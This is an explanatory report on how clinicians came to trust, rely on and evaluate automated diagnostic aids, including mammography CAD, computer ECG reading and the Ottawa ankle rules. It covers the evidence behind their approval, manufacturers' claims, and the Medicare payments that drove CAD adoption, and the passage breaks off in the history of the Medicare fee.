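# How professional trust in automated diagnosis was built and lost: mammography CAD, computer ECG reading and clinical decision rules

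## Three kinds of automated diagnostic advice, and how to judge them

Automated diagnostic advice is a statement about a patient that comes from a computer program or a fixed written rule instead of a colleague. Doctors have worked with such advice for more than half a century, and three forms have a long record. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image for a human reader to look at again. This report covers CAD for mammograms (breast X-rays), which companies sold from 1998, before deep learning. In computer ECG reading, a program prints diagnostic statements on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A decision rule is a short, tested list of findings that a clinician uses to decide whether a patient needs a test or to estimate how likely a disease is.

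The clinician makes the final decision with all three kinds of advice. They differ in when the advice arrives and how much of the diagnosis it contains. A CAD mark only shows where to look, an ECG statement can be a complete diagnosis, and a decision rule usually settles one narrow question, such as whether to order an X-ray.

### Marks on a mammogram

Radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, go through large volumes of screening films to find very few cancers, under 1% according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. They miss some of those cancers because their eyes never settle on the right spot. Others they notice and wrongly dismiss. CAD's makers aimed it at the oversights. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998, and its approval order, in the FDA's *Premarket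 Approval (PMA)* (1998), gives the purpose as marking regions that may deserve a second review once the radiologist has finished the initial reading. (The maker's studies, as Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported them, put the gain at almost 88 cancers found in 100 instead of about 80.)

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes how a rival system, Second Look, works. An operator feeds the films into a scanner, which digitises them with a laser beam. One detector then searches for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can accompany a cancer. It filters the image to intensify small bright spots, separates them from the background by local brightness, and analyses the shape of each. It keeps only clusters of more than three specks, each within 3 millimetres of another. A second detector works on a coarser version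 of the image and picks out bright, roughly round areas that might be masses. The system then compares the candidates from all of a woman's films and selects the set most likely to contain a cancer. It prints small copies of the films with marks called prompts, which are rectangles around suspicious clusters and ellipses around suspicious masses.

The manufacturer instructed radiologists to read the films as usual, decide whether the woman needed more tests, and only then consult the printout and look again at the marked places. If radiologists follow these instructions exactly, a prompt can add a recall but never cancel one. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* points out that radiologists must also not drop a suspicion of their own because the software left it unmarked. But the operator put the printout in the case folder before the reading began, so following the prescribed order depended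 on the radiologist's discipline.

Most CAD prompts are false because developers tune the software to miss few cancers and leave radiologists to dismiss the false marks. A missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, which is the reason *Image analysis in medical imaging* gives in defending this policy. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

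### Statements on an electrocardiogram

ECG programs are much older. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021) traces them to two laboratories in Washington, DC. Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration Hospital, began in 1957 with three leads, each recording the heart's electrical signal from a direction at right angles to the other two. Cesar Caceres and his team at the National Institutes of Health followed in 1959. They used the standard 12-lead ECG and the criteria that doctors already applied to it, but their program later fell out of favour because it processed one lead at a time. Commercial programs arrived in the early 1970s.

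*Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* (Corabian 2002), a review for a Canadian health research foundation, describes how computer ECG systems work. First, a measurement program cleans the signal, finds the waves in each heartbeat and measures their height and duration, often after merging many beats into one representative beat. An interpretation program then turns the measurements into diagnoses, a step the two Washington laboratories had already approached differently. Caceres's approach applies criteria, much as a textbook would. If the R wave in a certain lead exceeds 1.5 millivolts, for example, the program prints a particular statement. Pipberger's approach computes probabilities, so it also requires figures for how common each disease is among the patients being tested, and someone has to adjust it for each clinic.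 Because Pipberger's probabilities had to add up to 1, the probability of a patient's first abnormality fell when a second one developed, even though the first was still present.

The printout lists the heart rate, the rhythm and any abnormal waves, along with diagnostic statements. It gives no reasons for these statements, and the program cannot interpret the tracing in light of the patient's history as a trained reader would. A doctor does this during over-reading, which is the review and correction of the computer ECG reading. At the Mayo Clinic, Ralph Smith trained technicians to over-read, and they eventually worked on their own. Unlike the CAD prompt, the diagnostic statement is usually on the page before the doctor has formed a view. It helps less experienced clinicians most, and Corabian found that the programs had won acceptance as a fast, reasonably accurate aid for them, but these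 clinicians are also the least able to spot a wrong statement.

### A checklist for an injured ankle

A clinical decision rule can be used without a computer. Researchers derive it from patient data, whereas a guideline may rest on expert consensus, as *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* explains. The standard example is the Ottawa ankle rules. Only about 15% of emergency department patients with ankle injuries have a significant fracture, but almost all used to get an X-ray. In the early 1990s Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa set out to identify the patients who could safely go without one. Doctors recorded a standard set of findings for each patient before anyone knew the X-ray result. The team then analysed 20 candidate findings with recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits patients by whichever finding best separates fractures from sprains. *Decision rules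 for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) reports the refined rules.

The rules, in the wording of *Assessing Compliance With Ottawa Foot and Ankle Rules in the Emergency Department* slightly simplified, call for an ankle X-ray if the patient has pain around the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and at least one of these:

- tenderness along the back edge or at the tip of either malleolus
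- inability to bear weight

They call for a foot X-ray if the patient has pain in the midfoot and at least one of these:

- tenderness over the navicular, a bone on the inner side of the midfoot
- tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal, on the outer side
- inability to bear weight

A doctor can memorize the whole rule and see why it gave its answer. The doctor also supplies the inputs, so a poor examination can make a good rule give the wrong answer. A negative answer has a consequence that it lacks in CAD, because a patient to whom no item applies goes home without an X-ray. Stiell's team therefore made it their priority to miss no fractures, and in the 1993 validation the refined rules caught all 69.

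### Five measures and one screening round

Suppose that 1,000 women come for screening and 5 of them have breast cancer. The radiologist has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 91%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags; specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Both figures are realistic. The reviews that *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer* brings together report sensitivities from 55% to 91% and specificities from 84% to 97%. On average, the round then ends like this:

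| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.25 | 0.75 | 5 |
| No cancer | 89.55 | 905.45 | 995 |
| Total | 93.8 | 906.2 | 1,000 |

The radiologist finds about 4 cancers and calls back about 90 healthy women to do it. The recall rate, the share of screened women called back for more tests, is 9.4%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 4.25 divided by 93.8, or about 4.5%: one recalled woman in 22 has cancer. In general, if *p* is the share of people who have the disease,

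positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 0.005, healthy women outnumber sick ones 199 to 1, so a 9% error rate among the healthy produces far more recalls than an 85% detection rate among the sick. A small gain in specificity therefore greatly reduces false recalls. At 97% specificity instead of 91%, the radiologist would recall about 30 healthy women per 1,000 screened instead of 90, and one recall in eight would be a cancer. Some programmes do better still. Among the 22,673 women in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, two radiologists read each film and a conference settled the doubtful ones. They recalled 3.1% of the women and found 5.07 cancers per 1,000, or roughly one cancer in six recalls.

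The same arithmetic applies to the ankle rules. In 144 young patients, *Ottawa Ankle Rules* found a specificity of only 54.8%, far lower than any mammogram reader's, but the positive predictive value was still 35.8% because about a fifth of the patients had a fracture.

In the table, the radiologist misses 0.75 cancers per 1,000 women, so even perfect CAD prompts could add no more than that. If the prompts also lead the radiologist to recall one more healthy woman in every hundred, there will be 10 extra recalls per 1,000. Missed cancers are so rare that researchers need about 100,000 women to have 75 to study, while the extra recalls become apparent within weeks.

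False alarms are also easier to count than missed cancers. A clinic knows its recall rate and its cancer detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 screens) as soon as the work-ups are done. The median detection rate for US physicians is 4.4, according to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*. To measure sensitivity, a clinic also has to find out which of the women it cleared turned out to have cancer. Taiwan's national programme follows them for twelve months, according to *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next round. All eleven screening guidelines in *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* use the recall rate, but only seven use the interval cancer rate.

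The fifth measure, the AUC, applies when a reader or program gives a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. Sensitivity and specificity then depend on the chosen cut-off, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the trade-off between them at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, an interpretation that *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) made widely known. In the example, pairing each of the 5 women who have cancer with each of the 995 who do not gives 4,975 pairs. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher rating, with ties counting half. A coin toss scores 0.5. Since every pair has one woman from each group, the rarity of the disease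 does not affect the AUC. A tool with an excellent AUC can therefore still produce a great many false alarms, and someone must choose a cut-off before anyone can use it.

All of these measures except the recall rate, which is a plain count, require knowing who is ill. Biopsy and follow-up mostly settle that for breast cancer, but ECG diagnoses are harder to confirm. Catheter studies or an autopsy can confirm an old heart attack, but for a rhythm disturbance the ECG itself is the main evidence, and an expert's reading is often the only standard available. The choice of standard can reverse a ranking. *Automated ECG Interpretation* gives the case of a patient with a thickened heart muscle and a normal-looking ECG. A criteria-based program and the cardiologist both call the tracing normal, and both miss the thickening. The CSE project, a large European comparison, tested 15 programs on 1,220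 people whose diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG. For the 12-lead ECG, Corabian gives a median accuracy of 76.6% for the probability-based programs, 76.3% for the cardiologists and 69.3% for the criteria-based programs. When the organisers instead took the cardiologists' consensus as the truth, the criteria-based programs came closer to it than the probability-based ones.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

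These figures don't measure what clinicians do with the advice. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. It makes reliance more likely, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. A doctor who thinks highly of an ECG program may still re-read every tracing because the hospital requires it, while a more sceptical colleague may sign the printout unchecked at the end of a long shift. In the clinic, trust is willingness to act on advice without fully checking it, and reliance is whether clinicians follow the advice, check it or ignore it.

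People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or too little, which they called disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* gives a medical example of disuse. Radiologists re-read old mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers, and CAD marked some of the cancers, but the radiologists still did not recall the women.

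Radiologists who reject 97 of every 100 marks are right nearly every time, so it is hard to blame them. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and that many occurred because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The 4.5% in the worked example is a case of this. When prompts are nearly always wrong, readers learn to dismiss them, including the few that matter.

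So more trust is not always better. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted only if the tool's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the tool worse (or better), and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, it came from something else, perhaps an attractive interface. They add that trust always concerns a particular job, which they call a contract. A radiologist may have good grounds to trust CAD to point out calcifications but no grounds to trust it to declare a breast healthy. On their definition, a doctor's trust can be unwarranted even when the tool is excellent, and it can do no harm until the tool or the patients change.

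Hospitals can rarely degrade their own software on purpose to test whether users notice, so they need a looser standard. Trust is warranted when it matches what the evidence shows about the tool in the use at hand, and distrust can be warranted in the same way. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) presents warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust in a two-by-two table, while acknowledging that real trust is messier.

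### What each kind of study can show

Few doctors can inspect how an ECG program works, so they have to base their trust on its track record. Jacovi and colleagues observe that this means trusting the evaluation, which requires that the cases in the study resemble future cases and that the score measure the job the user cares about. Researchers can choose the cases in a test set, but those cases may be less realistic than data from ordinary practice, which nobody controls.

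In a stored-case test, the most controlled kind, researchers run the tool on past cases whose true diagnosis they know. The test is quick and repeatable, and researchers can include as many examples of a rare disease as they like. CADx Medical Systems, the maker of Second Look, ran the software on 930 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis, and it marked the cancer in 791, or 85%. This is a sound estimate of how often the software marks cancers that radiologists have already found. Because every case was a cancer, it could not measure specificity. It also did not show whether radiologists would act on the marks, since none took part in the test.

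A reader experiment measures how advice changes clinicians' decisions. Clinicians judge the same cases with and without advice, or with advice that the experimenters know to be wrong, and the experimenters compare the results. The setting is artificial, because readers know that no patient depends on them and that the set probably contains more disease than a normal day's work. In the interval-cancer experiment above, readers recalled 16.9% of the negative cases even without CAD, a rate that would overwhelm a screening programme.

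Registries collect results from whole regions and link each screen to any later cancer diagnosis. They can include the required 100,000 women, and they show how the tool performs in ordinary clinics. Their weakness is that clinics that buy CAD may differ from those that do not in their staff or patients, and statistical adjustment removes only the recorded differences. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* describes how two large cohort studies by overlapping groups of researchers reached rather different conclusions about CAD.

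An audit is a smaller study in which experts review a batch of real outputs, count the errors and trace what happened next, for instance whether the over-reading doctor corrected a false statement. Audits show more clearly than any other method how mistakes go uncorrected. But they usually have no comparison group, and the auditors often have to use their own opinion as the reference standard.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or clinics get the advice, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the advice. This is the strongest evidence that a tool changes what happens to patients. Such trials are slow and expensive, especially when the outcome is as rare as a missed cancer, and the manufacturer may have replaced the software by the time the results come out. Researchers sometimes use weaker designs instead.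 *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) reports a controlled trial without randomisation, in which one hospital adopted Stiell's ankle rules and cut its ankle X-rays by 28%, while another carried on as before.

In surveys, clinicians report what they think of a tool and how they use it. This is the most direct way to learn about trust as an attitude, and it can reveal reasons that recall counts cannot, such as fear of a lawsuit. Surveys are a poor guide to a tool's accuracy, which respondents may never have had a chance to check. They are a fair guide to reliance at best, since clinicians who report checking every printout may not do so late in a night shift.

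## Tests on stored cases, the evidence that first won approval

The FDA (1998) announced on 29 June that R2 Technology, a small Californian company, had won approval for ImageChecker with studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The claimed rise from about 80 to almost 88 cancers found in 100 came from those studies. The agency's outside advisers had already backed ImageChecker unanimously. At their meeting, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, the FDA medical officer William Sacks said the system could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for review than radiologists would otherwise identify.

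At the miss rate in the worked example, 40,000 ordinary screening mammograms would contain only about 30 missed cancers. R2 needed many more, which it could find in the film archive. The figure of 88 is therefore best read as an estimate of what radiologists could have found with the device.

The announcement omits the calculation, but a simple one fits its figures. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists find, they miss another 20, of which about half are oversights and half look benign. A device that only marks areas to check can help with the 10 oversights. If it marks about three-quarters of them and radiologists accept every one of those marks, the number of cancers found rises from 80 to between 87 and 88.

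R2's own figures were more favorable. In Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), the company suggested that radiologists overlook as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detects up to 85% of those. At those upper limits, the device would help find nearly 13 more cancers in every 100. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told the magazine that the device was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He wondered whether radiologists would pay its list price of $179,500. In February 1999 the FDA approved R2's protocol for a post-approval study, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*, a copy of the agency's record.

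### Missed cancers from the archive

Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published the method in 2000, in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*. They collected more than 1,000 biopsy-proven cancers from nearly 300,000 screening mammograms at 13 hospitals and centres, as R2 announced in AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000). For 427 of these cancers, they also obtained the woman's previous mammogram. In 286 of the earlier mammograms, they could see something at the spot where they knew the cancer had later been found. Panels of radiologists then read those 286 without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 of the cancers had warranted a recall, which the researchers counted as missed. ImageChecker marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

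They also compared the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed the system, and found no increase (8.3% before, 7.6% after). They concluded that CAD could have cut the missed cancers by 77% without increasing recalls.

The word "potentially" matters because no radiologist looked at a prompt on any of the 115 films. The software marked the films after the fact, and the researchers counted each correct mark as a cancer found. The 77% becomes a real gain only if radiologists act on every correct prompt. They must also keep finding the cancers that the software leaves unmarked as often as they did before, or the additional misses will offset the gain.

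CADx, the maker of Second Look, tried to correct for the first half of that assumption. Its researchers gathered 377 earlier mammograms of women who later had a cancer diagnosis, and three radiologists read them blind. In 177 cases at least one radiologist asked for more tests at the spot where the cancer later appeared. Second Look marked 111 of those cancers, or 62.7%. CADx then weighted each mark by the share of radiologists who had picked out the cancer unaided, so a mark on a cancer that only one had flagged counted as a third. The weighted total was 80.3 cancers. CADx divided this by 306, a deliberately high estimate of how many cancers had been visible on the earlier films, and claimed a reduction of at least 26.2% in missed cancers.

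The FDA summary treats this discount as a worst case, since the readers may have missed some cancers that a prompt would have shown them. That is fair, but at least one of the three readers had asked for more tests in 313 of the 377 women (83%), and in 136 of those 313 none of the readers had pointed to the right place. These readers were also suspicious and working in an artificial setting. A radiologist who has spent the morning dismissing false prompts is probably less likely to act on a correct one.

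A third system, MammoReader, had an easier test. The FDA's summary for it, which Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces under the name of a related product, describes how three radiologists compared each woman's earlier film with the later one that had led to her diagnosis. They knew where the cancer was and judged whether they would have recalled her if someone had pointed it out. After applying a similar discount, the maker concluded that 23% of the women could have had their cancers found an average of 14 months earlier. The summary acknowledges that this may be too high because the judgments were unblinded. Another problem is that MammoReader did best on the cancers that radiologists were least likely to dispute. It marked 74% of those that all three thought worth a recall, but only 46% of those that just one did.

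The other half of the assumption was that readers lose nothing elsewhere. Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes a reader experiment that measured this. Without CAD, radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, and with CAD they found 30.1%. For marked cancers, sensitivity barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%. A British reader study later tested the assumption more directly.

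The makers' evidence on recalls was mixed as well. Ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms before and after consulting Second Look, and the software led them to recall 20 more women, a rise from 16.6% to 17.2%. CADx called this rise insignificant. The FDA's public summary nevertheless told patients that Second Look increases the need for extra X-ray views, ultrasound examinations and biopsies, and that medical personnel considered the increase acceptable. With MammoReader, recalls rose from 15.1% to 18.1%. The effect varied widely between radiologists. One radiologist's recall rate rose from 19% to 30% with the software, while another's fell from 18% to 15%.

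### Claims on the label

R2 made stronger claims after the approval. Diagnostic Imaging's *new version r2 technologys cad system clears fda* reported that version 2.2 of R2's software marked 98% of microcalcifications and 86% of masses, with a fifth fewer marks overall. But R2 had tested it on data from the same trials that supported the 1998 approval. This is a weak test of a new version, because developers who know where the old one failed can fix those failures without making the software better on films they have never seen.

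The company's executives expected this version to add 14,200 early detections for every 100,000 cancers that mammography finds. By March 2001, in AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001), R2 put the figure at up to 20,500. The FDA's record of the label claim for version 2.2, copied in beudamed's *P970058 S012*, has 30,500. (The last two differ by a single digit, so one of them may be a typing error.)

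In February 2002 the FDA approved a more careful wording of R2's claim for ImageChecker. It now said that the product could bring earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers found by screening in women who had had a previous screening mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier. The old claim had covered all detected cancers, including those in women with no earlier film on which a cancer could have been missed. By October, when Medicare was already paying extra for CAD, R2 had another approved claim, a reduction in missed cancers of at least 33.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002). The new figure was a share of missed cancers, a different and smaller group than detected ones, but a hospital buyer who compared the two percentages could easily have thought that the product had improved.

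It was just as easy to treat a potential gain as an actual one. The Radiological Society of North America titled a press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (RSNA 2004). The release reported another retrospective count, in which CAD had marked 71% of missed cancers on films taken at least a year before the diagnosis.

### One cancer among thousands of marks

Counts of missed cancers don't show how often the software marks the mammograms of healthy women. When MammoReader's maker ran the software on 300 consecutive routine exams, it produced 1,099 marks, about 3.7 per woman, almost all of them false.

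CAD's most optimistic supporters have estimated that it helps radiologists find a fifth more cancers. Radiologists find four or five cancers per 1,000 women screened, so a fifth more is about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. If the software places two to four false marks on each woman's films, radiologists have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find that extra cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *study questions accuracy breast cad* reports an estimate of about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer marked.

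One extra cancer per 1,000 women is a generous estimate. It is more than the 0.75 per 1,000 that the radiologist misses in the worked example, so some of the extra cancers would have to be ones that would otherwise have been found only at a later screening round. On the FDA's 1998 figures, CAD adds 8 cancers in every 100. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that makes 0.4 extra cancers per 1,000, or one for every 2,500 women. The radiologist dismisses 5,000 to 10,000 marks for each extra cancer found.

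A test set full of cancers makes the software's marks look far more reliable than they would be in routine screening. When MammoReader ran on films of women with cancer, about 40% of its marks fell on the cancer. Among 1,000 women screened routinely, 5 of whom have cancer, it would place about 8 marks on cancers and some 3,650 elsewhere, so the share of correct marks would drop to roughly 0.2%. Radiologists would already have seen most of those 5 cancers without the software. Researchers later used cancer registries to look for the promised gain in ordinary US clinics and did not find it.

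### An independent truth for ECG programs

Makers of ECG programs had less control over their most important test, the CSE project, because its organisers ran rival programs on the same independently diagnosed cases. The project was also larger than earlier comparisons. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* lists a 1974 comparison of six programs on around 250 ECGs, a 1981 comparison of two programs on 300, and a 1988 comparison of three unnamed programs on 200.

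Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) reported results for nine programs and eight cardiologists in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*. Of the 1,220 people whose ECGs were interpreted, 382 were controls. The others had an old heart attack (infarction), a thickened heart muscle (hypertrophy) or both. The table gives the median score of each group.

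| | Programs | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Controls correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy found | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy found | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Anterior infarction found | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Inferior infarction found | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| All cases correctly classified | 69.7% | 76.3% |

The cardiologists did better on every line. On the first line, which matters most for routine use because most people tested are healthy, the median program raised a false alarm in 8.7% of the controls, compared with 4.0% for the cardiologists. In a preoperative clinic, those extra false alarms would outnumber all the missed cases of hypertrophy.

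The programs also differed greatly from one another. The best correctly classified 97.1% of the healthy controls as normal, about as many as the best cardiologist (97.6%). The worst classified only 86.3% correctly, so it called nearly 14 in every 100 healthy people abnormal. This difference of almost 11 points is more than double the gap between the median program and the median cardiologist. A hospital could therefore learn little about its own program from the finding that "computers are nearly as good as cardiologists". When the organisers combined the programs' readings, the result was almost always more accurate than any single program, and combining the cardiologists' readings had the same effect.

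Checking an ECG program against evidence from outside the ECG takes more work than having a panel of experts label the tracings, which could be done in a few weeks, but it can show whether the program is better than the experts. Suppose ultrasound scans have confirmed a thickened left ventricle in 100 patients, and cardiologists reading the ECGs find 64 of them. A program that copies the cardiologists exactly agrees with them every time and misses the same 36 patients. A second program finds 80, including the cardiologists' 64. The scans show that it is better, but it would be marked wrong 16 times if the cardiologists' readings were the standard. If experts define the truth, a program can at best equal them, and a developer who tunes it to their opinions will remove whatever it does better than they do.

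Mammography is only partly protected from this problem, because a biopsy settles whether a lump is cancer but somebody has to find the lump first. Second Look detected 85% of cancers on films that had led to a diagnosis, but only 62.7% of the cancers that radiologists had missed. The biopsies were equally reliable in both groups, so the difference came from how the cases got into the archive. The lower figure is the relevant one, because the device is meant to catch what radiologists miss.

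The rigour of the CSE study narrowed its scope, and its diagnostic groups do not include rhythm disturbances, a large part of daily ECG work. The organisers also warned that their design may have favoured the probability-based programs.

### Formula against judgment

Psychologists had been running tests of this kind for decades. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons of predictions that experienced people and formulas made from the facts of a case, such as which prisoners would offend again or which students would fail a course. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the person. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially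 better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well.

The usual explanation, a convincing one, is that a formula always gives a finding the same weight, while a person's weighting varies between Monday morning and Friday evening. Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting a person overrule the formula. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the prediction. Most later writers accept this but argue that clinicians make such exceptions far too often, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

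The best-known medical example came from Leeds, where the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues wrote a program for acute abdominal pain. It applied Bayes' theorem, with the simplifying assumption that findings are independent of one another once the disease is given. For a disease *D* and findings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

P(*D* | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ∝ P(*D*) × P(*s*₁ | *D*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *D*).

The program starts from how common each disease is among patients with acute abdominal pain. It multiplies that by how often each of the patient's findings occurs in the disease, and ranks the diseases by the result. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972) reported on 304 patients. The program's diagnosis was right in 91.8% of them, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient, a difference of about 37 people. The patients were new, which made the test harder than one on old records.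 But the study still just compared the program's diagnoses with the doctors', and de Dombal's team concluded only that such a program was likely to help in a small percentage of cases.

The cardiologists in the CSE study did better than the surgeons in Leeds, but the two results are hard to compare because the computers had different tasks. In Leeds, doctors took the history, pressed on the abdomen and recorded what they found, and the computer only combined the findings. Most of Meehl's and Grove's formulas were also given their findings. An ECG program has to find the waves itself, and CAD has to find the lump, so both can fail before they weigh any findings. The older studies are therefore good evidence that formulas combine findings well, but much weaker evidence on whether a machine can detect them.

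The Leeds program also relied on tables that described Leeds patients and the way Leeds doctors recorded tenderness or nausea. It did worse when doctors in Copenhagen tried it on their own patients.

### The same test for newer programs

Regulators have since moved away from counts of marks. An FDA panel concluded in March 2008 that reader studies should be the primary analysis for detection software, according to Medical Device Daily. The rule that now governs ImageChecker and its successors, quoted in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires evidence that the device improves readers' performance in its intended population. In a study of a mammography program cleared in 2020, 14 radiologists read 240 stored cases, and their AUC rose from 0.769 without the program to 0.798 with it, according to Innolitics. That is about 3 more correctly ordered pairs in every 100. The program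 alone had an AUC of 0.79.

Researchers are also counting missed cancers in archives again, now with much better software. Lunit (2025), which sells AI for mammograms, cites a study in which AI flagged 333 of 1,110 interval cancers (30%) on films that radiologists had cleared. It also cites a study by Nanaa and colleagues in which AI flagged 23.5% of interval cancers and cleared 96% of women without cancer. In about three-quarters of the flagged cancers, the AI marked the right place. It correctly located half of the cancers that had been visible and suspicious on the film, but only 12.6% of those where the film had looked normal.

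This is an advance on CAD. At 96% specificity, the AI flags 40 of every 1,000 healthy women, whereas MammoReader left several marks on the average woman's films. With 0.75 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the second study's figures imply about 230 healthy women flagged for each interval cancer flagged, compared with thousands of false marks for CAD. But Warren Burhenne's team also inferred that women whose cancers were flagged would have been treated earlier, and that still depends on a radiologist believing the flag.

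Researchers now use the same kind of test to evaluate language models on whole diagnoses. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the solver asks questions and orders tests step by step. Their best system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Experienced doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The gap is strong evidence of the system's skill on hard cases. But journals publish cases because they are unusual, and nobody in the set was healthy. The researchers therefore could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with an ordinary complaint, the more common error in general practice.

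Moving a program to a new site can also cause trouble, as it did for de Dombal's program in Copenhagen. De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial mammography AI on stored films from a Scottish screening service that used different equipment from the AI's earlier tests. At the preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the service recalled. Recalibrating the threshold on local films lowered the AI's recall rate to 13%. They also found that a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, although nobody had changed the AI.

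## How payment and adoption ran ahead of proof

FDA approval alone did not lead many radiologists to use CAD. In 2001, three years after ImageChecker came on the market, American radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In April of that year Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay extra for it. Radiologists used CAD on 27% of screening mammograms in 2003, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of those covered by Medicare.

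### Counting CAD from insurance claims

To collect Medicare's extra fee for CAD, a practice had to enter a billing code, so researchers can count uses from claims. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues did this for women aged 68 to 89, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Rao and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, counted all fee-for-service claims from 2004 to 2008. In those years, screening mammograms grew by 2%, while the number read with CAD grew by 91%, from 2.3 million to 4.3 million. John Keen of Stroger Hospital in Chicago and colleagues instead contacted facilities that had digital machines, according to Radiology Business.

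| Year | Share using CAD | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare screens, women aged 68 to 89 (Fenton) |
| 2003 | 26.9% | the same |
| 2004 | 39% | all fee-for-service Medicare screens (Rao) |
| 2008 | 74% | the same |
| 2008 | 91.4% | digital mammography facilities (Keen) |
| 2016 | 92.3% | the same |

The facility figures are the highest, presumably because a facility counts as a user even if it runs few of its films through the software. The choice of denominator can also change the figure a good deal. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) lists another Medicare study that put CAD use at 33.1% in 2008 and 2009, less than half of Rao's figure. That study followed a sample of enrolled women and probably divided by all of them, screened or not. All these counts still show CAD use rising quickly.

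### Fifteen dollars, then nineteen

The fee began with section 104 of the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000. The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, explained the section to its payment contractors in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). Congress had set two temporary rates for April to December 2001.

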